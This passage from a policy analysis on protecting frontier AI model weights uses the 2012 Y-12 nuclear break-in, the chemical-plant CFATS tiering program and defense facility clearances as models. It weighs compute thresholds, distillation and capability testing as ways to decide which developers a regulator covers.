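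The new order leaves most testing and maintenance details to each site's security plan and contract. A federal official must approve the plan, only the government may accept a security risk, and a contractor that breaks an approved plan can face a civil penalty. But the order itself sets no deadline for repairing a broken camera, and the lack of a firm deadline mattered a great deal at Y-12.

### The night of July 28, 2012

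Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security in fiscal year 2012 and had a reputation as one of the best-protected places in the country. Oak Ridge Today's report on the charges named the intruders as Megan Rice, Michael Walli and Greg Boertje-Obed. *Security Snafu* (Liang, 2012) described them as an 82-year-old nun and two other antiwar activists.

The fullest official account is the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), published a month after the break-in. Early in the morning, the activists reached the band of fences, sensors and cameras around the uranium building and cut a hole in the outermost fence. Several alarms went off, and the guards knew of them immediately.

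The fixed camera covering that spot had been out of service for about six months. A guard inside the building checked the area with a movable camera instead. The rules prohibited this unless the camera was locked in position, partly because an intruder can watch a camera turn and stay out of its view. The camera picked up the activists getting through the barriers, but the guard did not notice them. Another guard silenced a local alarm without looking through the gun port or the viewing glass.

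The activists cut through three fences, defaced the building and beat on its outer wall with a hammer. Guards mistook them for maintenance workers and told investigators that crews often arrived in the dark without notice. The plant superintendent's office said there was an approval procedure for such work that involved the guard contractor. The Inspector General could not reconcile the two accounts.

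Nobody promptly sent a guard to investigate. When one arrived, he stayed briefly in his vehicle to take a cell phone call from a supervisor, and he did not notice the activists until they walked up and "surrendered". He left his weapon holstered, failed to protect it from them, and let them wander and take things out of their backpacks. A supervisor drove up and told him to provide cover while the supervisor put on protective gear, but the guard kept looking away toward other parts of the site. The supervisor secured the scene, and a lieutenant locked down the whole protected area. Agents from the Inspector General's office made the arrests.

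The Inspector General's public account does not give the length of the intrusion. The activists had time to cut three fences and deface a wall, and the intrusion ended because they gave themselves up.

### How the defenses had decayed

Besides the broken camera, a feature on another security device was not working. If working, it would probably have detected the activists as soon as they entered the fenced zone. Neither security nor maintenance staff knew how long the feature had been broken, because routine tests checked only whether the device was sending a signal.

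Repairs were slow partly because Y-12 classed its cameras as "security significant" rather than "critical", the label used by at least one other weapons site, the Pantex plant in Texas. The department required work on critical equipment to begin within 24 hours, but NNSA's own policy gave no time limit. A senior contractor official at Y-12 said that critical repairs should take five to ten days, but acknowledged that this was a goal, not a requirement.

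While it waited for repairs, the site relied on compensatory measures, such as sending a guard to look whenever an alarm sounded near a broken camera. Federal officials on the site told investigators that they could not press the contractor for repairs as long as it had recorded the fault and put such a measure in place. One said that cost and risk considerations could make a stopgap permanent. Guards often learned that a camera was down only when they tried to use it, so they could not compensate for it until then.

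A senior NNSA security official thought that false alarms and the overuse of compensatory measures might have made the guard force complacent. This is consistent with the behavior of the guard who silenced an alarm without looking, but the DOE Office of Inspector General did not report how often alarms had been false.

Responsibility for security was also split between two contractors. One ran the plant, including its cameras and sensors, and the other supplied the guards under a separate contract with NNSA. The guard company had raised many concerns about an $85 million security upgrade. A joint working group judged a number of them significant, but the plant contractor's project manager classed many of these as improvements to make later. Earlier, in 2006, the Inspector General had found that the gun ports in 90 new concrete barriers were too small for the sights on the guards' weapons.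 The guard company had a chance to correct the measurement before construction but did not.

However, separate contracts can't be the whole explanation, because GAO found in its 2010 review that the Nevada Test Site and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina also had them.

Cost-cutting also removed some layers of security. During construction of the uranium building, NNSA abandoned a plan for an extra barrier around it. One official said the building was strong enough without the barrier, while others blamed the budget. In December 2011 NNSA told the site to plan for a smaller security budget, and the guard company ended its nightly interior patrols and reduced its roving ones. The maintenance staff had to both install the upgrade and repair old equipment without extra people, so the backlog grew.

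Contractor and federal officials received a list of broken equipment every day, but nobody worked out the combined effect of the faults. The site's ratings stayed high because they relied on the contractors' assessments of themselves. The federal site office based its quarterly reports on those assessments, and NNSA based its ratings on the quarterly reports. A department review in May 2012 found a high probability that the site would detect intruders, but the reviewers looked only at the alarm system and did not test whether anyone would respond to it.

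This reliance on contractors was a deliberate policy. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2014) describes reforms that the department and NNSA made between 2009 and 2012. NNSA's budget for physical security had roughly doubled to $728 million, and officials had complained that the rules were burdensome. NNSA replaced the department's security directives with its own, which gave contractors more authority to accept risks, and both bodies cut back their inspections. Officials said the reforms helped control costs and raise productivity, but NNSA had little data to show it. The department and NNSA later found that some of the changes at Y-12 had contributed to the break-in.

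Like the earlier reforms, the 2026 order aims to lower costs and give each site more freedom. It differs in that only the government may accept a risk, but this rule will help only if the federal official checks the equipment as well as the plan.

### What happened afterwards

The plant stopped operations for two weeks. It reclassified the cameras as critical within a day and began repairs, but one repaired camera failed again within days. The guard company cancelled a plan to cut 70 jobs. Prosecutors charged the activists with trespassing and damaging property.

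After the break-in, the National Nuclear Security Administration ordered the contractor running Y-12 to explain why it should keep its contract. The agency also gave that contractor control of the guards, so one company managed both the guards and the cameras.

During the follow-up inspection, an inspector riding with a guard company official found a copy of a written test in the official's patrol vehicle the day before guards were due to take it, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General. The inspectors had to rewrite the test. The office's *Special Report* traced part of the problem to an email that asked for comments on the questions without specific instructions to keep them from the guards. In 2004, the Inspector General had found a similar problem at Y-12, where two members of the guard force had seen computer simulations of an exercise's scenarios beforehand.

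According to POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, Y-12 spent more than $50 million on new security equipment, but a team of experts still concluded that the system needed extensive reengineering. At headquarters, NNSA reorganized its security office twice and started and later dropped an inspection program. Some NNSA officials described the period to GAO as "chaotic", and GAO blamed the lack of an overall plan.

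### Whether a better attacker list would have helped

The Y-12 break-in strongly supports doubts about the value of describing the attacker, since more detail about the attackers would not have repaired the camera. The site had a secret list of attackers it had to defend against, but people far weaker than the terrorists on such lists reached the building. The department's 2003 list had even included violent activists, along with spies, criminals and disgruntled employees.

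Poor specification and poor upkeep are different failures. A specification fails when it omits a type of attacker or underestimates one. The 2003 list arguably had this flaw at sites where terrorists might have set off a crude bomb, and the department repeated the mistake when it was slow to add drones. Upkeep fails when the operator chooses a suitable defense but lets it decay. The evidence from Y-12 points mostly to poor upkeep, because working equipment would probably have detected the activists.

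That reply is largely right, but cost links the two failures. Tougher lists after 2001 required more guards and equipment, the rising cost led to the reforms, and the reforms reduced the inspections that might have caught the decay. If a government told AI developers to withstand a foreign intelligence service but didn't arrange for anyone to pay for the upkeep, the defenses could look right only on the day they were approved.

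A full mock attack based on the list can also expose poor upkeep. A mock intruder at Y-12 would have tested the fence, the camera, the guard watching the screen and the guard in the car together. The review in May 2012 tested only the first parts of that sequence. The trials should also include weak attackers, because a guard force that practices only against a paramilitary assault may be slow to recognize three people with a hammer as a threat.

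The break-in shows that the outer layers of defense could fail together while every official report on them was favorable. It does not prove that terrorists could have stolen uranium, because the activists never got inside the building, and its walls were part of the defense.

### Signs an inspector could look for

An inspector at the invented developer could look for the same kinds of decay, mostly in records that the company would already have.

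| What went wrong at Y-12 | What it might look like at the developer |
|---|---|
| A key camera stayed broken for about six months | A monitor on outgoing data has been down for weeks, and no rule sets a deadline for fixing it |
| Tests checked only that a device was sending a signal | The monitor appears to be running, but nothing happens when the inspector copies out a large dummy file |
| Stopgaps became permanent | Security exceptions have no end date, or a manager keeps renewing them |
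| A guard silenced an alarm without looking | Analysts close most alerts within seconds and give no reason |
| Guards took intruders for maintenance workers | The security team can't tell a planned overnight copy of the weights from an unplanned one |
| Separate companies ran the cameras and the guards | The developer and its landlord each believe that the other one answers a door alarm |
| Nobody added up the daily list of faults | Several minor faults lie along a single route to the weights |
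| High ratings rested on the contractors' own reports | A good security score comes from a questionnaire that the company filled in itself |
| Guards could have seen a test in advance | Staff know when a mock theft will take place |

False alarms will probably be the hardest of these problems for the developer. The 200 people with access to the weights use them in their daily work, and a routine job can move as much data as a theft. A high number of false alarms therefore doesn't by itself indicate neglect. The inspector could pick 20 alerts that analysts had closed, including some from nights and weekends, and ask for the evidence behind each decision. If the analysts can't explain why they judged an alert harmless, they may be dismissing alerts without checking them, as the guard at Y-12 did.

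The leased data centers need a different check because no single company has all the records. The inspector could choose one door alarm from the past month and ask the landlord and the developer separately who responded to it and when. Conflicting answers would be a bad sign, for example if each company said the other had responded.

The department's older rules offer a useful model for handling stopgaps. DOE's *Safeguards and Security Planning* required a site that wanted an exemption to list any compensatory measures and state how long it expected the exemption to last. The developer could keep a similar register that lists each broken or missing control, the person responsible, and the date when the stopgap must end. After the break-in, federal officials at Y-12 favored Pantex's practice of requiring government approval for compensatory measures. An AI regulator could not approve every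 small workaround, but it could require developers to get its consent for any that protects model weights and lasts longer than a month.

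## Deciding which developers are covered: risk tiers for chemical plants

The Energy Department owns its weapons sites, so it knows where they are and which rules apply to each. A regulator of private companies first has to find out which sites are dangerous. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) did this for the chemical industry from 2007 to 2023, under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) program. According to GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, about 45,000 American sites made, used or stored hazardous chemicals in 2023. The program had designated about 3,200 of them, or 7 percent, as high-risk, and only those had to write and carry out a security plan.

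An AI regulator would also need a way to decide which developers to cover. A rule for everyone who trains a model would include university students, while a fixed list of today's leading developers would miss any that emerged next year.

### From a list of chemicals to a tier

The program's rules, in part 27 of title 6 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), list more than 300 "chemicals of interest", each with a threshold quantity. A site that reached the threshold for a listed chemical had 60 days to complete an online survey called the Top-Screen, which gave DHS the information to decide whether the site was high-risk.

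For example, DHS's *Appendix to Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2007) set two thresholds for chlorine, a poisonous gas used to make plastics, paper and medicines, because terrorists could use it in two ways. The threshold for chlorine they might release on site was 2,500 pounds. DHS took that figure from the Environmental Protection Agency's accident rules. Those rules looked at each industrial process separately, but DHS added up nearly all the chlorine on the site because attackers could open several tanks at once.

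Terrorists might also steal chlorine and use it elsewhere. The threshold for theft was only 500 pounds, and it counted only chlorine in containers fit for transport, such as cylinders and tank cars. A plant with 2,000 pounds in a fixed tank and six full 100-pound cylinders would cross both thresholds, because it would hold 2,600 pounds in all and 600 pounds in transportable containers. Getting rid of the cylinders would bring it below both thresholds.

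Under DHS's general formula for gases as toxic as chlorine, the theft threshold would have been 45 pounds. DHS raised it because American industry made 11 million metric tons of chlorine a year, so the lower figure would have burdened many manufacturers and been hard to enforce. The threshold therefore depended on both the amount of chlorine that could kill and the number of sites the government could handle.

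The department made similar compromises elsewhere. It set the propane threshold at 60,000 pounds instead of the usual 10,000 for flammable chemicals, mainly to spare farms, restaurants and other small users. It dropped acetone and urea because bomb makers who use them also need hydrogen peroxide or nitric acid, which are easier to control. But the department could order a chemical site to take the survey even if it held nothing above a threshold. If a site failed to answer, the department could presume that it was high-risk.

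DHS used the survey to place each high-risk site provisionally in one of four tiers, with the most dangerous sites in Tier 1. The site then had 90 days to submit a vulnerability assessment, which described its critical assets, possible attackers, weak points and ways to fix them. After reading the assessment, DHS confirmed or changed the tier.

The site also had 120 days from the department's notice to submit a security plan. The plan had to meet 18 performance standards on subjects including fences, shipping, sabotage, computer security, background checks, training and emergency response. Sites in higher tiers needed stronger measures, but DHS could not reject a plan for lacking a particular measure. GAO explained in an interview that measures that suited an oil refinery in Texas might not be feasible for a corner store in rural Iowa. One standard required sites to test their security equipment,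 correct faults and respond promptly to failures, the same duty that Y-12 neglected.

If the plan looked adequate on paper, DHS authorized it and sent an inspector, usually with 24 hours' notice. If the inspector found that the site met the requirements, the department approved the plan. Inspectors were supposed to return every two years after that. Sites in the top two tiers had to repeat the survey about two years after approval, and the others after three. Any high-risk site that materially changed its operations had 60 days to submit a new survey. A site that broke the rules first received an order to comply. If it still did not comply, DHS could fine it more than $41,000 a day or shut it down.

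### Slow reviews and old guidance

In April 2013, GAO reported that the formula used to assign tiers relied mainly on the deaths and injuries an attack might cause, and left out economic damage and each site's vulnerability. GAO also estimated that DHS would need another seven to nine years to review about 3,120 security plans waiting for a decision.

The complaint about vulnerability needs some care when applied to AI, because a formula that includes vulnerability might move a well-defended company to a lower tier, where it could legally weaken its defenses. It would be safer to base the tier on possible harm and use vulnerability to schedule inspections. The backlog is a smaller worry, because there are few frontier developers. Mitch and colleagues think the small number would let a regulator deal with each one more directly.

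DHS was also slow to implement some of the standards. The 2007 rules required sites to identify workers with terrorist ties, but DHS didn't start checking names for the riskiest sites until December 2015, or for all high-risk sites until July 2019.

Computer security had the opposite problem. The department issued guidance early, but GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020) found that the program had not updated it in more than ten years and had no process for reviewing it routinely. At a chemical plant, outdated computer security guidance weakens one of 18 standards, and the fence still keeps people away from the tanks. An AI developer's main asset is a file, so the same neglect would undermine most of its defense. DHS was planning stricter physical and computer security standards, according to Dark Reading's *CISA to Congress*, but it lost its authority before it could issue them.

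### After the law expired

Congress had never made the program permanent. According to Bloomberg Law's *Terrorist Vetting, Chemical Oversight Skipped Under Rule Gap* (2023), lawmakers failed to pass a last-minute renewal, and the program's authority ended on July 28, 2023. High-risk sites could then decide for themselves how much security they needed.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that ran the program, described the first four months in an HSToday article. CISA had been inspecting an average of 160 sites a month and finding security gaps in more than a third of its inspections. At those rates, it would have made about 6,400 more inspections by the end of November 2026 and found gaps in more than 2,000 of them. According to GAO, inspectors had earlier found intrusion detectors that nobody was monitoring and background checks that were missing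 or incomplete.

The agency could also no longer make new sites complete the survey, so it lost track of where the chemicals were. It estimated that at least 180 such sites had acquired dangerous quantities in those four months.

The companies and trade groups that GAO interviewed regretted losing the terrorist checks most. When the law expired, CISA was continuously checking about 500,000 people who had or wanted access to sensitive areas against the government's terrorist watchlist, and it had been adding about 300 people a day to that group. CISA estimated that about 41,000 people gained access without a check in the first four months after the law expired. Companies can't run these checks themselves because the government doesn't let them search the watchlist.

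Over the life of the program, the checks identified 13 people on the watchlist, or about one in every 38,000 people reviewed. A match does not prove that the person was planning an attack. But the checks cost CISA only about $500,000 a year, which works out to roughly $300,000 per match, and they may also have deterred people from applying.

Kelly Murray, who was CISA's associate director for chemical security, argued that the missed checks would probably have found a known or suspected terrorist in the first four months. The record supports this only weakly. Thirteen matches in about seven and a half years is about one every seven months. At that rate, the chance of at least one match in four months would be a little under half. The chance may have been higher by 2023, since the early checks covered only the riskiest sites.

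By late 2026 the government had not replaced the program. CISA still offers voluntary help through its ChemLock service, but it has cut most on-site assessments. Its active staff for chemical security fell from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later. In September 2026, GAO recommended that CISA find a way for companies to voluntarily have their workers checked, and seek new legal authority if necessary. DHS refused, citing legal, privacy and resource concerns, and asked GAO to treat the recommendation as already carried out.

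Nobody knows how much less secure the plants have become. CISA had not assessed the effects by June 2026, and GAO judged the old inspection data too unreliable to use because of how CISA now stores it. CISA had claimed that the program improved security at high-risk sites by an average of nearly 60 percent, but outsiders would now find it hard to check that figure.

An AI law with an expiry date would carry the same risk. If Congress wants the chance to reconsider the duties, it could let them expire but keep the register of developers and the vetting service, which are cheap to run and slow to rebuild.

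### Whether the industry wanted it

CISA said the industry it regulated supported the program. The agency has an interest in saying so, but GAO's interviews partly support the claim. All six companies and three trade associations called the loss of the terrorist checks their most significant challenge. They also missed being able to discuss weaknesses candidly with CISA staff who knew their plants. GAO warns against generalizing from these interviews to the whole industry.

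The companies' support is most credible where the government provided something they could not buy. It is weaker evidence that they liked paying for fences, guards and alarms. Companies that have already bought the equipment may also favor rules that make their competitors buy it.

Critics object that such programs are costly, especially for small firms, and duplicate other rules. Mitch and colleagues found that security rules deterred some small businesses from seeking defense work. The chemical program reduced the burden by exempting 93 percent of sites from its main duties and letting the rest choose their own security measures.

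Congress had avoided some duplication by excluding sites under certain other federal programs. GAO's *Chemical Security* (2020) counted about 3,000 excluded sites under the Coast Guard, about 150,000 public water systems and more than 25,000 wastewater plants. It found that other programs had requirements or guidance that generally matched at least half of the 18 standards. That finding supports the critics' concern about duplication, since a second full set of rules would have repeated much of the first. But it also means that up to half of the standards could be left uncovered. Water utilities also use chlorine, so a utility could hold as much as a factory without having the factory's duties.

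Giving developers credit for equivalent security measures is a better remedy than excluding them from the rules. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a high-risk chemical site could submit a security plan from another government or industry program if DHS agreed that it gave the same level of security. Under a similar rule, the invented developer could get credit for measures it already takes under its defense contract, and the regulator would check only the rest.

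### Training compute as the threshold quantity

For AI, the usual counterpart to pounds of chlorine is training compute, the number of computing operations used to train a model. California's law already uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. Mitch and colleagues use compute to define three illustrative tiers in their proposed SAFE-AI regime.

| Tier | Training compute | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
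| 1 | More than 10^26 operations | A security plan for defending against states, regular audits, and break-in tests by government teams |
| 2 | 10^23 to 10^26 operations | A security plan for meeting a fixed set of controls, and a yearly audit |
| 3 | Fewer than 10^23 operations | Registration of models, basic controls, and self-certification |

Compute has two advantages as a threshold. A developer can estimate it before training starts, so a regulator can require the defenses to be ready before there is anything to steal. The number also comes from ordinary business records. Mitch and colleagues present compute as a rough stand-in for how capable a model is, and they would leave the exact thresholds to a board that could change them.

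But a fixed amount of compute becomes a worse measure of risk over time, because it produces a more capable model almost every year, whereas five hundred pounds of chlorine are as poisonous today as they were in 2007. If better algorithms keep halving the compute a model needs about every eight months, a developer that needed 2 × 10^26 operations this year could match the result with 10^26 eight months later, and would drop out of Tier 1. Ten halvings would take less than seven years and cut the compute needed about a thousandfold, so a model with the same abilities could move from the top of Tier 2 to Tier 3, where the developer certifies itself.

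The board could lower the thresholds to keep up, but each cut would also bring in less capable models that used as much compute. DHS faced a similar difficulty with propane and chose to miss some small stocks rather than survey every farm.

### How a distilled model escapes

Distillation lets a developer get around the threshold even if algorithms stop improving. The developer trains a small model, the student, to imitate the answers of a large one, the teacher. The student may keep much of the teacher's ability in the areas it is trained on, though rarely all of it, and training it takes far less compute because it learns from a model that is already trained.

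Suppose the hypothetical developer trains its flagship model with 3 × 10^26 operations, then uses 5 × 10^24 operations to distill it into a smaller model. The smaller model's own training compute would put it in Tier 2, but it might be nearly as useful as the flagship to a thief who wanted help with hacking. Its smaller file might also be easier to steal unnoticed.

SAFE-AI would partly prevent this, because it assigns tiers to labs rather than individual models. The hypothetical developer would be in Tier 1 because of its flagship, and a sensible regulator would apply the same protection to the student. But a second company could buy access to the flagship, collect a large number of its answers and train its own student on them. If that training took 5 × 10^24 operations and the company had no larger model, it would be in Tier 2 and would not have to defend against states.

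A company can also hold dangerous model weights without having trained a model. A developer might install its flagship model on a customer's premises, or a cloud provider might store a copy. The chemical rules covered whoever possessed the chlorine, whether or not they had made it. A compute threshold that applies only to developers would leave the customer's copy uncovered, making it a thief's first target.

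The chemical rules suggest several fixes. When assessing the risk of theft, DHS counted the whole of a gas mixture as chlorine if at least 9.77 percent of it was chlorine. Similarly, if a developer trained a model mainly on another model's answers, an AI rule could add the other model's training compute to the developer's total. The second company's total would then be just over 3 × 10^26 operations, which would put it in Tier 1. The regulator would have to decide what share of the training data must come from another model to trigger the rule. The second company might not know how much compute the other model had used, and it might hide where its training data came from.

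DHS also set a lower threshold for chlorine that a thief could carry. A regulator could likewise set a lower threshold for models that fit on a few portable drives. It could also keep the power to order testing of any company, whatever its compute, as DHS could require any plant to complete the survey. This power matters most, because no rule for counting compute will cover every way to make a capable model with little of it.

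### Capability tests as the survey

In the chemical program, DHS used the threshold quantity only to decide who had to complete the survey, and it assigned the tier afterwards. SAFE-AI would use compute for both purposes. It would be better to use compute to decide who must take a set of capability tests, and the results to decide the tier.

Such tests would measure what a thief could do with the model, for example whether it can break into a well-defended network or guide a novice through making a pathogen. They would cover a cheap or distilled model that came to the regulator's attention, because they don't depend on how the developer made it. They could also exempt a developer that used a lot of compute to train a model with little dangerous ability, such as one that only forecasts the weather.

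Capabilities are harder to measure than quantities of chlorine, though, because a model's test scores depend on how skillfully and how long the testers try. A developer that wants a low tier has a reason not to try hard. The chemical program had people at each site attest that their answers were accurate, and an AI regulator could require the same of developers. The regulator should also choose the tests, run some of them, and presume that any model the developer refuses to test belongs in the top tier.

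The testers should use a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests, since a thief could remove the refusals. Testing only the public version would leave out the harm a stolen model could do, like recording how much chlorine a plant holds without estimating the harm from a release.

Timing is the other weakness. A developer can test a model only after training at least part of it, and by then the weights exist. The chemical deadlines would make this worse. A site had up to 60 days for the survey, 90 for the vulnerability assessment and 120 for the security plan, or 270 days if it did them one after another, not counting the government's reviews. A developer could train and replace a model in that time.

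The compute estimate could close this gap. A developer planning a training run of more than 10^26 operations would have to meet the Tier 1 requirements before starting, and could ask for a lower tier if tests showed that the finished model was less dangerous. For smaller runs, the developer would test the model at set points during training and pause to improve its security if the results exceeded a set threshold. It should also test again after any substantial further training. Chemical sites had 60 days to report a major change, which is long enough for a developer to alter a model several times.

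### Where the invented developer belongs

The hypothetical developer would start in Tier 1 because its flagship model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. It would probably stay there unless the tests found that the model had surprisingly little ability. The developer's size would not affect its tier, since the theft of the same weights from a start-up with 30 employees would be about as dangerous.

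The chemical program assigned tiers to sites, so the same approach could put parts of the company in different tiers. Suppose one of its two leased data centers holds the flagship model and the other runs only the distilled model. The first would be in Tier 1. The second would start in Tier 2 if the regulator counted only the distilled model's own compute, and would move up if the tests showed that this model could do most of what the flagship can. The office, which holds know-how but no weights, would have no tier, so protecting it would require a separate rule.

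The rules would also need to specify who is responsible for security at each data center. When several owners or operators shared a fenced chemical site, DHS could treat it as one facility or as several. Treating the developer and its landlord as a single facility would suit the Tier 1 building, because neither could then blame the other for a security lapse, as the contractors at Y-12 could blame each other.

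Checking employees against the terrorist watchlist would help this company very little. The chemical program found one match for every 38,000 people, and at that rate the chance of finding any among the company's 200 employees with access would be about half a percent. A foreign intelligence service would also be able to avoid the check by recruiting someone who was not on the list. A broader check, such as the FBI's for pathogen laboratories, would suit the company better.

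Even a developer placed in the correct tier may face requirements that are too weak. Mitch and colleagues want Tier 1 developers to withstand attacks by states, but they describe the performance standards as generally consistent with SL3 and SL4 on RAND's scale. SL3 does not cover attacks by states, so the rule for Tier 1 should set SL4 as the minimum.

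## Admitting a company: facility clearances for defense contractors

The government could order any plant to answer the chemical program's survey, but a defense contractor can enter the defense security program only if a federal agency or a company already in the program asks the government to admit it. A company that passes receives a facility clearance, which is a finding that it is eligible for access to classified information. Despite its name, the clearance concerns the company's owners and managers rather than its buildings.

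President George H. W. Bush created the National Industrial Security Program in January 1993 with Executive Order 12829. It replaced the separate programs that agencies had run for their own contractors. The detailed rules cover classified information "disclosed to or developed by contractors". They began as a Pentagon manual, which the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) turned into a regulation, part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) runs the program for the Pentagon and 35 other agencies. According to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), the agency oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities and an estimated 90 to 95 percent of the government's classified contracts.

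### From sponsor to clearance

A company cannot apply for its own clearance. Under eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a government contracting office or a cleared contractor may sponsor the company once it needs classified information, which can be as early as the bidding stage. According to *Getting a Facility Clearance*, Jones's July 2026 guide for contractors, DCSA drops cases in which the work requires only background checks or entry to a military base.

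The company must exist under American law, be located in the United States, and have a record of honest dealing. It must also appoint a senior manager who answers for the whole program, a facility security officer, and a senior official for insider threats. One employee may hold more than one of these posts. Anyone in these posts needs a personal clearance, and the facility security officer and the insider threat official must be American citizens.

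DCSA can also require other "key management personnel" to obtain clearances. Jones notes that this group includes anyone with direct or indirect power over the company's management, so an investor with a veto on the board could belong to it. The board can instead formally exclude such a person from classified information, but only if DCSA agrees. DCSA also examines parent organizations separately and may require a parent to hold a clearance at least as high as its subsidiary's. AI developers would be unusual cases, because a nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors and a trust with no shareholders of its own can elect directors of Anthropic.

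The company then signs a security agreement, DD Form 441, in which it promises to follow the manual and to let government reviewers in. Either side can end the agreement with 30 days' notice, so the company can in effect drop these duties by giving up its access to classified information. Nuclear plants can't opt out of their security rules this way, because they can't operate without a license.

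DCSA publishes no average time for the whole process. Once DCSA accepts a sponsorship, the company has 20 days to submit its ownership documents and forms, and 45 days to submit its key managers' fingerprints and requests for investigation. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) reports that investigations took 227 days for a top secret clearance and 156 for a secret one in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026, counting only the fastest 90 percent of industry cases. For a top secret clearance, 45 days of paperwork followed by 227 days of vetting comes to about nine months, roughly the total of the chemical program's deadlines. DCSA may grant an interim clearance in the meantime, at its sole discretion.

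DCSA receives 1,500 to 1,700 facility clearance applications a year and returns 67 percent of them as incomplete, often because the ownership chart shows the applicant's staff instead of its chain of parent companies. It issued 1,132 clearances in fiscal year 2025 and had 247 cases pending.

Contractors blame the agency as well. MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, wrote its *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2026) under a Pentagon contract, drawing on interviews, questionnaires and focus groups with 105 organizations. Participants described a "checklist mentality" at DCSA and said that agencies often didn't want to sponsor newcomers or didn't know how. MITRE concluded that the law was seldom the problem and that officials were applying it slowly and inconsistently. Its evidence comes mainly from companies that want easier entry, but the return rate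 supports them, since a process in which two packages in three are sent back is plainly hard to follow. DCSA has a new handbook in draft, and ClearanceJobs reports that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is backing a tool that helps companies prepare cleaner applications.

### What foreign owners have to give up

Foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) is the part of the process that would trouble AI developers most. A company discloses its foreign ties on Standard Form 328, a questionnaire that covers shareholders, directors, debts, income and contracts. A company with unresolved FOCI is ineligible for a clearance until it agrees to a remedy that satisfies DCSA.

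The remedies in section 117.11 of eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* become stricter as the foreign owner's power over the company grows.

| Remedy | Foreign owner's position | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Holds shares but has no right to a board seat | The board formally bars the owner from classified information |
| Security control agreement | Has a right to a board seat but does not control the company | Cleared American outside directors join the board and oversee security |
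| Special security agreement | Effectively controls the company | Outside directors outnumber the owner's representatives, and the most sensitive secrets may require a further government finding |
| Proxy agreement or voting trust | Effectively controls the company | Cleared American citizens take over nearly all the owner's votes, leaving it a say in a few matters such as a sale or merger |

A proxy agreement takes the most control away from the owner, but it lets the company work with classified information of any category. A special security agreement lets the owner keep a say in the business, but it can limit which contracts the company may take. Congress also generally bars the Pentagon from awarding contracts that require the most sensitive categories of information to companies controlled by a foreign government, unless the Pentagon grants a waiver.

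Several frontier developers have foreign shareholders, including sovereign funds. Anthropic listed the Qatar Investment Authority and GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, among the investors in its September 2025 funding round. In December 2024, xAI named the Qatari fund, the Oman Investment Authority and MGX, a state-backed Abu Dhabi firm, among its investors. SoftBank, a Japanese company, said at the end of 2025 that it owned about 11 percent of OpenAI.

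None of these holdings appears to give the investor control. If the investor has no right to a board seat, a board resolution would probably be enough. If it has the right to appoint a director, the company would probably need a security control agreement. Nothing here suggests that a developer would need a proxy agreement, so foreign money alone is a weak reason to think these companies could not be cleared.

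Foreign influence is harder to deal with when it doesn't come from owning shares. When OpenAI announced Stargate, its data center venture, in January 2025, it named MGX as one of the first equity funders. A developer that depends on a foreign state for its next data center may listen to that state more closely than to a shareholder with 6 percent. The questionnaire covers contracts and debts, so it can reveal such ties, but a resolution that bars the investor from secret documents would not end the dependence.

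The questionnaire would also be a large job for a company with customers all over the world. At a March 2026 meeting of the program's advisory committee, NISPPAC (2026), an industry member complained that a question about agreements with foreign persons was so broad that companies took months to answer it. She also asked that companies get more than the current 30 days to report a significant change. A developer in the middle of a funding round might have several such changes to report. According to MITRE, reviewing and remedying FOCI commonly takes 40 weeks or more, and final approval of an agreement can take years.

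### What happens after admission

A clearance has no expiry date. DCSA uses security reviews to check that the company still deserves it, and Pentagon guidance generally schedules these every 12 or 18 months. Reviewers rate the company's security program and set deadlines for fixing problems.

In fiscal year 2025, DCSA completed 4,634 reviews, up from 3,618 two years earlier. More than 99 percent of the companies it rated received a rating of satisfactory or better. It also handled 815 security violations, mostly cases of classified information found on unclassified computers. Companies reported most of the violations themselves, and DCSA had closed 576 of them by September 2025. Another 1,032 weaknesses remained open, 78 percent of them for 90 days or less.

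Those ratings are more credible than Y-12's were, because government staff give them. But they cover only the companies that DCSA assessed, about 49 percent of the 9,370 facilities due for an annual assessment, according to budget figures that Jones cites. Officials told GAO that they find 1.5 to 2.5 times as many vulnerabilities for each year a review is delayed. The companies that DCSA did not assess are therefore likely to have worse security than the ones with good ratings.

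The agency had 329 field staff for industrial security in 2025, or one for every 38 facilities. In 2023 it asked the Pentagon to fund reforms that would have added 230 inspectors and 164 computer security specialists, but the Pentagon had not acted on the proposal two years later. A corrective plan submitted to GAO in August 2026 includes moving staff into industrial security and scheduling reviews according to risk, with the work due by the end of September 2027.

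Companies that keep no classified material on their own premises get the lightest supervision. About 5,000 facilities, 40 percent of the program, report to one national center, which had 11 civil servants and 47 contractors in June 2025. All 12 of GAO's focus groups of DCSA regional staff criticized the center, saying it had too few people and a limited effect on risk. An AI developer might well be supervised by this center if its engineers read classified documents only at a government site and it had no foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) to resolve.

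Procedures, training and decisions about who may see classified information made up 58 percent of the open vulnerabilities in 2025, and computer security made up 11 percent. The low share for computer security does not prove that contractors' networks are secure, because reviewers can find a missing training record more easily than a hidden intruder. A regulator that used these inspectors to check how AI developers protect model weights would need to add people who can search for hidden intruders.

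DCSA rarely sanctions companies. It can invalidate a clearance, which stops the company from winning new classified contracts but lets existing work continue if the customer agrees, or it can revoke the clearance. In fiscal year 2025 it invalidated 24 clearances and revoked none. Invalidation would be worth copying in an AI regime, because a regulator is more likely to use a penalty that doesn't close the company.

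### Why a clearance would not reach the weights

A regulator might hope to put every Tier 1 developer through this process and have it guard its weights as contractors guard secrets. Existing law does not allow that, for reasons that take three steps:

1. A facility clearance creates duties toward classified information, and only a company that needs such information can get one.
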